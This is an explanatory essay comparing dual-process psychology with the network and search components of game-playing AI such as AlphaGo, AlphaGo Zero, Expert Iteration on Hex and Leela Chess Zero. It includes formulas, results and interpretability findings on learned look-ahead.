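# Fast and slow thinking in game-playing AI: Expert Iteration, AlphaGo and the dual-process analogy

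## Two kinds of thinking and two parts of a game program

The strongest programs for Go, chess and similar board games usually have two parts. One is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that are set by training on examples. Given a position, it takes milliseconds to return a probability for every legal move. The other is a tree search, which works through possible continuations move by move and takes far longer. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) compares the network to the fast, intuitive System 1 of dual-process psychology and the search to the slow, deliberate System 2. The paper builds on this comparison to introduce Expert Iteration, a training method in which the network learns to imitate the search and then guides the next search. How good the comparison is depends partly on what psychologists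 mean by the two systems, and they disagree about that.

### Dual-process theory

The psychologist Jonathan Evans published his heuristic-analytic theory in 1984, but by his own account it drew little interest at first. It caught on after his 1989 book *Bias in Human Reasoning*. In this theory, a quick process runs before the thinker is aware of it and supplies an answer. A slower, conscious process may then revise that answer or leave it alone.

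Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999. Kahneman adopted them in his Nobel prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), and explained the same distinction in *A perspective on judgment and choice* (2003) and, for general readers, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). One of his illustrations is a puzzle by Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents. Simple arithmetic shows that the answer is 5 cents, but 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong because they accepted the answer from System 1 without checking it.

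System 1 makes mistakes, but long practice can improve it by changing what comes to mind immediately. Kahneman gives the example of chess, where a master sees a position differently from a novice. He also cites research on fire captains, who rarely choose between options under pressure because usually only one occurs to them.

Five features matter most for a comparison with machines.

| Feature | System 1 | System 2 |
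|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast, with many operations in parallel | Slow, one step after another |
| Effort | Effortless | Effortful, and worse when a second task competes for attention |
| Awareness | Unconscious | Conscious |
| Explicit rules | Works by association | Can follow rules |
| When it runs | Automatically | Disputed: all the time, or only when needed |

The table is a composite. Kahneman's own list leaves out awareness and includes learning, where System 1 is slow and System 2 is flexible.

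Theorists disagree about the last row. Evans and Kahneman both think that System 1 answers by default and System 2 sometimes intervenes, a structure Evans later called default-interventionist. Kahneman adds that System 2 endorses every judgment at least passively, so in his version it never quite switches off, though its monitoring is lax. Steven Sloman thinks the two run side by side, with a conflict to settle when they disagree. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) summarizes the debate and explains a difficulty with each view. If System 2 starts only when something has gone wrong, some analytic process must already have been running to notice the problem. If both systems always run in full, the mind does a lot of unnecessary work whenever they agree. Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic proposed a hybrid in 2008, in which a shallow check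 is always on and deeper thought starts when the check finds a conflict.

The main criticism of the theory is that the features on the list do not reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out in 2011 that six either-or features can combine in 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 ways, but a strict two-system theory allows only two. Real thinking can mix features from both systems. For instance, a person can work through an explicit rule quickly and carelessly, and conscious thought does not always control what people do.

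Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, accept the observation but deny that it refutes the theory. They argue that the theory needs only one feature that one kind of thinking always has and the other never has, and they offer two closely linked candidates. System 2 thinking needs working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. It also involves hypothetical thinking, in which a person simulates possibilities and keeps them separate from beliefs about what is true. System 1 processes need no working memory and run autonomously. Evans and Stanovich treat speed, awareness and most of the other features as correlates, which often accompany the distinction but don't define it. They also write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead of systems, because the word "system" suggests exactly two mechanisms in the brain. Anthony and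 colleagues still used System 1 and System 2 four years later.

Experiments support the working-memory criterion. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, people judged whether conclusions followed from premises. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 10% when it was not. When later experimenters hurried participants or gave them something to hold in memory during the task, logical accuracy fell and believability influenced judgments more. If the extra burden had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, which would have weakened the effects of both logic and believability.

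The defenders' answer is reasonable, but it means that speed, the best-known feature of System 1, is weak evidence. On their account, a fast process need not belong to System 1, so anyone who sorts the parts of a program by speed alone is relying on a correlate. Ashton and Franklin also warn computer scientists that a program gains no scientific standing from psychology by having a "System 1" and a "System 2". They acknowledge that engineers have one advantage over psychologists, which is that they can build a machine with two separate parts and look inside to see what each one does.

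### Searching a game that is too large to search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Both players can see the whole board and the game involves no chance, so a program could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and working backwards from the results. The number of lines is roughly *b*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a typical position and *d* is the length of a game. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put *b* at about 35 and *d* at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes about 10<sup>123</sup> lines in chess and 10<sup>360</sup> in Go, too many for any computer ever to search.

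A program can reduce its search in two ways. It can cut the depth by stopping a line of play early and estimating who is winning, or cut the breadth by looking at only some of the moves. Chess programs had long relied on the first method. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a formula its builders had written by hand, but nobody managed to write a good enough formula for Go.

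Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, can work without an evaluation function because it estimates a position by playing games out from it and counting the results. The search keeps a tree of positions in memory, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it has tried. For every move *a* from a position *s*, it stores the visit count *n*(*s*,*a*), which is the number of simulations that included the move, and the total reward *r*(*s*,*a*) from those simulations, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Each simulation has four steps.

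1. Selection: starting at the root, the search goes down the tree, picking at each position the move with the highest score on the formula below.
2. Expansion: when the chosen move leads to a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it.
3. Evaluation: the search estimates the new position. In the plain version it does so with a rollout, a game that it plays to the end with random moves for both sides.
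4. Backup: the result travels back up the path to the root, and every move on the way gets an updated visit count and total reward.

When the time or the budget of simulations runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. Anthony and colleagues give the usual selection formula:

$$\text{UCT}(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here *n*(*s*) is the total number of visits to the position. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is a bonus for less-visited moves. It shrinks as the search visits a move and grows slowly while the search visits others. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms.

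If a position has had 100 visits, move A might have 80 of them and a 60% win rate, and move B the other 20 and a 50% win rate. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next simulation goes to B despite its lower win rate. If B's win rate stays at 50%, the search returns to A once B has had about 40 visits in total. With *c* = 0.2, the next simulation would have gone to A.

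With unlimited simulations, this procedure converges on perfect play. With a limited number, it can miss good moves, because a move that starts badly gets few further visits even if a brilliant reply lies five moves down. The plain formula also uses no prior knowledge of which moves are good. An untried move has a visit count of zero, which makes its bonus infinite, so in a Go position with 250 legal moves the search tries all 250, including absurd ones, before it tries any twice. By 2015 the best Go programs had added simple learned rules for picking plausible moves, and they played at the level of strong amateurs.

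### AlphaGo in 2016

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, developed AlphaGo. The program kept the tree search but added neural networks, using a policy network to reduce the search's breadth and a value network to reduce its depth.

A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues first trained one to predict the moves of human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human's move correctly in 57.0% of positions not used in training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then improved a copy by reinforcement learning, having it play against earlier versions of itself and strengthening the choices that led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It used no search, playing moves straight from its probabilities, and still won 85% of its games against Pachi,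 a good open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

A value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from it. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same final result, so a network trained on whole human games memorised who had won them. Its error was 0.19 on the games in its training set and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained on 30 million positions generated by self-play, each from a different game, and the two errors became 0.226 and 0.234. One pass through the finished network was almost as accurate as averaging many rollouts with the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

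AlphaGo then used both networks in its search. During selection, it still chose the move with the highest average result plus a bonus, but the bonus was now proportional to the policy network's probability for the move and shrank as visits to the move accumulated. AlphaGo therefore explored plausible moves first and might never explore an implausible one. During evaluation, it averaged the value network's estimate of the new position with the result of one fast rollout. This version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only the value network or only rollouts.

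AlphaGo's search worked better with the original policy network, which imitated human players, than with the copy trained further by reinforcement learning, even though the copy beat the original in four games out of five. This does not fit the simplest picture of intuition feeding deliberation. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players spread their choices over several promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

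AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 a version running on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on a full-size board without a handicap before. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, surpassed AlphaGo in 2017.

Researchers usually report such differences in strength in Elo, a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results. A player who leads by *D* points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>), so a player 200 points ahead should win about three games in four. At two seconds a move, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890 on a single machine with eight graphics processors and 3,140 on a network of machines with 176. That gap predicts that the larger version would win 81% of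 games against the smaller one. It won 77% in a tournament played at about five seconds a move.

Silver and colleagues also noted that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It chose them better and judged them more precisely, which they thought was perhaps closer to how humans play. Dual-process theory can be applied to this comparison in at least three ways. Anthony and colleagues treat the network as System 1, which supplies intuitions, and the search as System 2, which reasons with them. Another reading applies only the System 1 label, on the view that AlphaGo's achievement was artificial intuition alone, since computers could search long before it. A sceptic can reject both labels by arguing that neither the network nor the search has the features psychologists use to tell System 1 from System 2.

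## Expert Iteration: training a network on the results of its own search

Anthony and colleagues start from how people improve at board games. A player with good intuitions sees a few promising moves and spends her analysis on those. Repeated analysis improves her intuitions, which in turn make her next analysis more productive. In their view, reinforcement learning in games lacked the analysis. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, strengthens whatever choices led to a win. DQN, which DeepMind used for its 2015 Atari player, learns to estimate the future reward from each action. Both train a network that picks its moves without look-ahead, which in dual-process terms is a System 1 with no System 2 to train it.

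A 2017 blog post by the same authors, *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, compares the search to a chess player in a slow game and the network to the same player in blitz, where she has little time for each move. When she studies a position at leisure, she works through several moves and discovers which ones succeed. If a similar position comes up later in a blitz game, she sees a good move without working it out again. The post adds that nobody becomes an excellent player by playing only blitz, but that is a claim about people and needs its own evidence.

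This argument depends on search and the network complementing each other, not on speed, which is a weak test of System 1 anyway. A search examines one position in detail using the exact rules of the game, but nothing it finds carries over to the next position. The network can apply what it has learned to new positions, although it can't check its own suggestions.

### The training loop

Expert Iteration calls the network the apprentice and the search the expert. In ordinary imitation learning the expert is fixed, often a human whose decisions the program copies, so the method is of little use where no good expert exists. In Expert Iteration the expert improves whenever the apprentice does. Each round has four steps:

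1. The current network plays games against itself, and the program picks out positions from them.
2. The program runs a tree search from each position and records how many simulations went to each move.
3. It trains a new network to predict each move's share of the visits.
4. It uses the new network to guide the search, which makes the search stronger in the next round.

The program takes only one position from each game, as AlphaGo's team did for its value network. The network plays these games because it is much faster than the search and because its own games contain the kinds of position it will face. No trained network exists at the start, so in the experiments a plain tree search supplied the first examples.

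In each round, the next network can improve only as much as the search improves on the network guiding it. If the search is barely better than that network, the next network can gain little, even if it copies the search perfectly. If the new network still plays worse than the search, the difference is the part of the possible gain that training missed.

The second step takes up most of the running time because a search takes orders of magnitude longer than a pass through the network. The basic version of the algorithm discards its old examples after every round. The "online" versions keep some or all of them, so they need fewer new searches per round and can update the network more often.

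### Why visit shares teach more than the chosen move

The simplest way to train the apprentice is to show it the move that the search chose. Anthony and colleagues use the visit counts of all the moves instead. Writing π(*a*|*s*) for the probability that the network gives to move *a* in position *s*, training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

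The visit-share loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. Suppose a search of 10,000 simulations gives 5,200 visits to move A, 4,600 to B and 200 to C. Two networks both give A a probability of 30%, but one gives 60% to B and 10% to C, while the other gives 10% to B and 60% to C. A loss based only on the chosen move, −log π(A|*s*), is 1.20 for both, even though the second network gives its highest probability to C, which received only 2% of the visits. The visit-share loss is 0.91 for the first network and 1.70 for the second.

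The penalty for confusing two moves of similar strength is therefore small, so training can concentrate on the distinctions that matter. Shares also suit Expert Iteration because the next search will use the network's probabilities for every move, including those the current search did not choose, so the network needs to rank those moves correctly too.

### How the network guides the search

The search still selects moves with the UCT formula, which adds an exploration bonus to each move's average result. Expert Iteration adds a second bonus that depends on the network:

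$$\text{score}(s,a) = \text{UCT}(s,a) + w\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

The constant *w* sets the weight of the network's bonus. Anthony and colleagues tuned it to 100, close to the average number of simulations per move at the root. They also cut the exploration constant *c* from 0.25 in plain search to 0.05. As in AlphaGo, the network's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the simulation results gradually outweigh it.

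For example, suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 1%, but A's average result so far is 0.45 and B's is 0.60. The table shows both moves' scores at two points in the search. It leaves out RAVE, an extra term in the Hex program that gives quick early estimates of moves.

| Visits so far | Move | Average result | Exploration bonus | Network bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
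| 50 to A, 2 to B | A | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| | B | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 100 to A, 2 to B | A | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| | B | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1.01 |

After 50 visits to A, the search still selects A because the network's bonus outweighs B's better results. After 100 visits, it switches to B. It would have switched sooner without the network, so a wrong intuition wastes simulations, but the search can still correct it. Anthony and colleagues compare this to a human player who corrects an inaccurate intuition by looking ahead.

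If these were the only two moves and their average results stayed the same, A would end up with about 350 of 10,000 visits and B with the rest. The next network would then learn to give B a probability of about 96%, and the next search would start with B. The exploration bonus also makes the search try every move at the root at least once, so a low probability from one network does not permanently rule out a move.

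### Results in Hex

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other tries to connect left to right. A draw is impossible. All the experiments used a 9 × 9 board, and searches ran 10,000 simulations per move unless stated otherwise.

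The first experiments tested whether a network can learn from the results of a search. The team trained two networks on 100,000 positions from plain tree search, one to predict the move the search chose and the other to predict the share of visits it gave each move. They failed to predict the search's move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions. The visit-share network was still 50 ± 13 Elo stronger, enough to win about 57% of games between the two, which suggests that its errors were less serious. The team then added 300,000 positions from the network's own games, which raised its rating by another 120 Elo. The resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate. That margin could easily be luck, but even a draw would mean that the network played as well in one pass as the search did with 10,000 simulations.

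The network helped the search even more. Search guided by the network won 97% of games against plain search with the same number of simulations. Using the network doubled the time per simulation, so plain search could have run twice as many in the same time. That would have helped it very little, because plain search with double the simulations scored only 56% against its normal version.

The team used a longer run to test whether these gains build on each other. Once the program had about 550,000 positions, they added a value network and generated another 7.4 million search results. The new version clearly outperformed one that continued without a value network. Late in training, apprentice networks playing without search comfortably beat the full search experts that had trained earlier networks in the same run. This is the paper's best evidence that the loop works as described.

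The paper also compares Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, the method that AlphaGo's team had used to improve its policy network through self-play. Both methods started from the same imitation-trained network, and neither used a value network. Over five training runs of each method, Expert Iteration improved steadily and produced stronger networks for the same number of network evaluations. The online versions of Expert Iteration did substantially better than the basic one.

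The blog post suggests why. In ordinary self-play, a move gets credit if it beats one opponent, the network itself, which may have missed the right reply. A tree search recommends a move only after checking it for weaknesses and finding none, so the apprentice in effect learns to play against many opponents.

The final test was against MoHex, a Hex program with hand-built knowledge of the game. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. Anthony and colleagues only had access to MoHex 1.0, which they ran at three settings.

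| MoHex 1.0 setting | Games won by Expert Iteration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations per move | 75.3% |
| 100,000 simulations per move | 59.3% |
| 4 seconds per move, with its endgame solver | 55.6% |

At the last setting, MoHex took more than six times as long per move as Expert Iteration. The Expert Iteration program had learned without human games or any knowledge of Hex beyond the rules, and it was still improving when training stopped.

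An earlier version of the paper misidentified the opponent as MoHex 2.0 because of out-of-date documentation. The authors put MoHex 2.0 about 250 Elo above MoHex 1.0 on an 11 × 11 board, and usually a little less on smaller ones. A score of 75.3% corresponds to a lead of only about 190 Elo, so MoHex 2.0 might well have won. The authors therefore claim only that Expert Iteration is competitive with the best search programs, and they are especially cautious about the 11 × 11 and 13 × 13 boards that tournaments normally use.

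### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* in October 2017. Anthony and colleagues had published the first version of their paper in May 2017, after DeepMind submitted its paper but before that paper was published.

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that outputs move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. The network started with random weights and trained without human games. In self-play, the program ran 1,600 search simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and chose a move according to how often the search had visited each one. The search used the network's estimates and no rollouts. After each game, the program stored every position with each move's share of the visits and the eventual winner, and the network trained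 to predict those shares and the winner from the position. In a run of about three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself.

Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their own Hex program. This allowed DeepMind to train the value estimates on games in which a search chose every move. The Hex team didn't have enough computation to generate enough of these games, so it used games that networks played without search. DeepMind also tested each new network and adopted it only if it beat the current one, a check that the Hex team found unnecessary.

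Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games to find out what those games would have contributed. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

It is hard to tell how much of that result came from the loop. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) give most of the credit to the new training algorithm. But the technical paper also reports gains of about 600 Elo from a better network architecture and about 600 more from merging the policy and value networks. The Hex comparison with REINFORCE was far smaller than DeepMind's experiments, but it kept the architecture fixed, so it is better evidence of the loop's effect.

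### Later uses

Expert Iteration can also use an expert that does not build a search tree. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) replaced the tree with a copy of the network that adapts to the current position through REINFORCE updates during play. The resulting program beat MoHex 2.0 on a 9 × 9 board by 375 games to 273, although a version trained with tree search was stronger.

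Researchers have since applied expert iteration to mathematical proofs written in formal languages such as Lean, where software can check every step. AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) present in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, still searches a tree. Its final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier networks could not match even with far more search. Other systems replace the tree search with more computation by the network itself. In the standard form, which Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) use in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a language model writes many proofs and the next round trains it on the correct ones. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) instead runs the network for longer. It trains a fast language model on the final answers of a version that reasons at length, then uses the result to update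 the slower version. On 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the fast model went from 10 correct answers to 20 and the slow one from 14 to 22. The gains do not continue indefinitely. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that their prover settled into a few habitual styles of proof and stopped improving. To get past each plateau, they had it solve its old problems again and trained a fresh model on the cleaner proofs.

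## Whether the network is intuition and the search is deliberation

Anthony and colleagues match the network to System 1 and the search to System 2. But Kahneman, whose book made those labels famous, said in a January 2017 talk that AlphaGo's success belonged to System 1 and not System 2. He called Go a game of intuition and reasoned that System 2 works more on logic, which is much easier to program than intuition (Leaf, 2017, *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI*).

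*Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, by the computer scientist Michael Nielsen, had made a similar argument in March 2016. Nielsen explained that Deep Blue's hand-written formula combined more than 8,000 factors, most of which expressed what chess players already knew. That approach failed in Go because players judge positions by vague qualities such as "good shape". AlphaGo was new because its network learned something like this judgement from examples. Nielsen also warned that people use "intuition" for many mental activities, so a program that masters one may be no good at the others.

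Kahneman and Nielsen were both describing what was new about AlphaGo, but much of its strength could still have come from the older part, search. Nielsen attributes AlphaGo's strength to the combination of the two, while Kahneman's quoted remarks don't mention search.

The textbook *Learning to Play*, by Plaat (2026), finds at least a crude similarity between the two systems and the two parts of a game program. It pairs System 1 with recognition, approximation and the evaluation of positions, and System 2 with reasoning, exactness and search. Exactness suits older chess programs that tried every move to a certain depth, but Monte Carlo tree search samples moves and can miss good ones. Plaat also lists training under System 1, although he notes that training takes days and only the finished network is fast.

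Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, avoid this problem by separating how a system reaches an answer from how it learned to do so. They define System 1 as a single pass through a network and System 2 as a multi-step process, such as a tree search. Either can be combined with learning from fixed data or from interaction. AlphaGo's original policy network learned from human games and AlphaGo Zero's learned from self-play, but both count as System 1 because they choose a move in one pass. The analogy then depends on what the network and the search each do when the program chooses a move.

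### Playing strength with and without search

In DeepMind's 2017 tests, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was rated 3,055 Elo, only about 90 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui using search. With search, the full AlphaGo Zero program reached 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program, though nobody could check a prediction that extreme.

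Chess programs show the same pattern. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of similar design.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
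| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. With those gaps, the full programs should score about 98% and 96% against their own policy networks. The middle column already includes a little search, because a program that chooses moves with a value network must look one move ahead, trying every legal move and comparing the resulting positions.

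Kahneman's reading can explain how AlphaGo Zero's network alone came close in strength to a program that beat a European champion, but not the additional 2,000 or so Elo points that came from search.

The designers of these programs favoured networks that run quickly, because a search has to use them again and again. A network built to play without search might do better. To find out how much better, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It had 270 million adjustable numbers, compared with 27.6 million in AlphaZero's networks. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, a top chess program that relies on search, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and took about 8,864 days of computation. The transformer learned to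 predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, it makes a prediction for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without working through any replies.

The transformer's tournament rating was 2,299, almost the same as that of Leela's policy network. Against people playing blitz on Lichess it reached 2,895, which is grandmaster level, but the two ratings are not comparable because they come from different groups of opponents. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

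A network can thus learn much of what a search would find and reproduce it as a fast judgement, as the Hex network did when it matched its own search. The chess transformer still fell short of Stockfish, which was rated 2,711 and solved 99.8% of the puzzles at the setting that supplied the training data. Doubling the transformer from 136 million to 270 million parameters raised its rating by only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may require a new design rather than a larger network.

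### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without a search might do so by recognising patterns. Ashton and Franklin describe a trained policy this way and compare it to Herbert Simon's account of intuition, in which a familiar situation acts as a cue to information in memory. The network would then look up a move without considering what might follow. It might instead learn to do some look-ahead within a single pass.

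Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network processes a position through 15 layers in sequence. At each layer it holds a set of numbers, called activations, for every square of the board, and components called attention heads pass information between squares.

The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not, because these seemed most likely to require look-ahead. Each solution contains at least a winning move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up by the first player. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about the follow-up while choosing the winning move.

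The team first used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They changed each puzzle slightly in a way that strongly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they copied the activations of one square at a time from the changed puzzle into the original. At one of the later layers, patching the square where the follow-up would land lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Among the squares not involved in the player's two moves or in the change to the puzzle, the most influential one lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

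The researchers then looked for how this information reaches the network's choice. One attention head often linked the follow-up's landing square to the winning move's landing square. Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

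The third test used a probe, a small program trained to read specific information from the network's activations. Given the winning move's landing square, the probe identified the follow-up move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This result alone would be weak evidence, because a probe can find information that a network never uses. Together with the other two tests, it is strong evidence that the network's choice depends on a representation of a future move.

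The tests covered only difficult puzzles that the network solved, and they followed a single line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended them to longer and branching lines. He found traces of the player's third move and faint traces of the fourth, seven half-moves into the line. He also studied 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability about evenly between two good lines. Disrupting the squares of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one continuation.

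Cruz could not determine whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues studied matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and when checkmate is near, so it could be a specialised trick. But it also responds to similar patterns at several points in a line, as a more general method would. Either way, the network does more than match the current position to a stored move.

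### When the network discards a correct solution

Look-ahead does not always determine the move the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised November 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek applied the output stage of Leela's policy network to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. Its playing strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1,670 after the next-to-last and 2,268 after the last.

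The team found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the correct solution but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In 44% of these "forgotten" puzzles, the next-to-last layer still ranked the correct move first.

The network still represented the right continuation on the forgotten puzzles, even though it chose a different move. To check whether look-ahead had failed and the intermediate layers had found the right move by luck, the team repeated the three tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles. They found similar but somewhat weaker patterns. For example, the probe reached 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles.

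In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution required a sacrifice, but in 68% the network switched to a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. The later layers also favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference for safety caused the mistakes, the team changed the activations at the next-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The team had chosen the size of the change on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Changes in random directions helped much less. So there is good evidence that a preference for safe play is a main cause, although the causal tests cover only one network and don't show how its layers produce the preference.

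In the default-interventionist view, slower thinking may correct a quick first answer. Leela's network sometimes does almost the reverse. Within one fast pass, look-ahead finds the right move, and then a habit that works well in most positions overrides it.

### How the network's mistakes affect the search

The search can correct the network, but it depends on the network's move probabilities and estimates of who is winning. Mistakes in these two outputs have different effects.

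To measure the effect of bad move suggestions, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search on the forgotten puzzles with both the normal network and a version that took its move probabilities from the next-to-last layer. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the program played the correct first move. With a search of one position, the program plays the network's preferred move.

| Maximum positions searched | Normal network | Move probabilities from the next-to-last layer |
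|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search eventually corrects nearly all these mistakes, but the last layer's bad suggestions slow this down. This is expected from the selection formula, in which the network's probability has less influence as visits accumulate. The last layer is still useful overall. On the puzzles that the normal network solves unaided, the version without the last layer's suggestions gets only 76.7% right when it searches one position, but 98.6% when it searches eight.

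A wrong estimate of who is winning is harder for the search to correct, because the search averages it into the move's score. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the kind of search Leela uses to produce training data, which stopped after a median of 861 visits on these puzzles. It failed to favour the correct move in only 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In most of those 49, the value network rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search gave that move few visits. Stockfish confirmed that the move was winning in every case.

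The rules of the game are the search's one source of information outside the network. If a line reaches checkmate, the rules determine the result, whatever the network estimated. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, so they are a favourable test for search. When no line reaches the end of the game, more search helps only if the network evaluates the later positions more accurately than the current one. AlphaGo also used rollouts to check the network's estimates, but AlphaGo Zero did not use them.

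### A difference in kind or in amount

Applying the psychologists' features to each part gives mixed results. The last three rows of the table cover the features Evans and Stanovich treat as defining: whether a process runs autonomously, whether it needs working memory and whether it involves hypothetical thinking.

| Feature | Network alone | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One pass, in milliseconds | Many passes, one simulation building on another |
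| Effort | The same computation for every position | Adjustable, with weaker play on a small budget |
| Awareness | No evidence | No evidence |
| Explicit rules | Learned associations | Applies the rules of the game at every step |
| When it runs | At every position the search evaluates | Normally on every turn |
| Working memory | Activations for a single pass | A tree that grows during the search |
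| Hypothetical thinking | Traces of future moves in some positions | Explicit future positions, separate from the real board |

The network is faster than the search and takes less effort, which fits the analogy but doesn't show that the two differ in kind. Ashton and Franklin mention the same problem in psychology, where one task may take longer than another because it needs more processing rather than a different kind. Most of the work in AlphaGo Zero's search is running the same network up to 1,600 times.

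The network and the search both run automatically, so autonomy doesn't separate them either. They also don't fit either of the main theories of how the two systems interact. Leela's search runs whether or not there is a sign that the network's first answer is wrong, whereas a default-interventionist System 2 would run only after such a sign. The search also depends on the network at every step, so it doesn't produce a rival answer in parallel, as System 2 does in Sloman's theory.

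Working memory and hypothetical thinking are better grounds for saying that the search differs in kind from the network. Running the network 1,600 times on the same position would produce the same answer every time. The search benefits from the extra computation because it uses the rules to create new positions, stores what it finds in a tree and compares the results.

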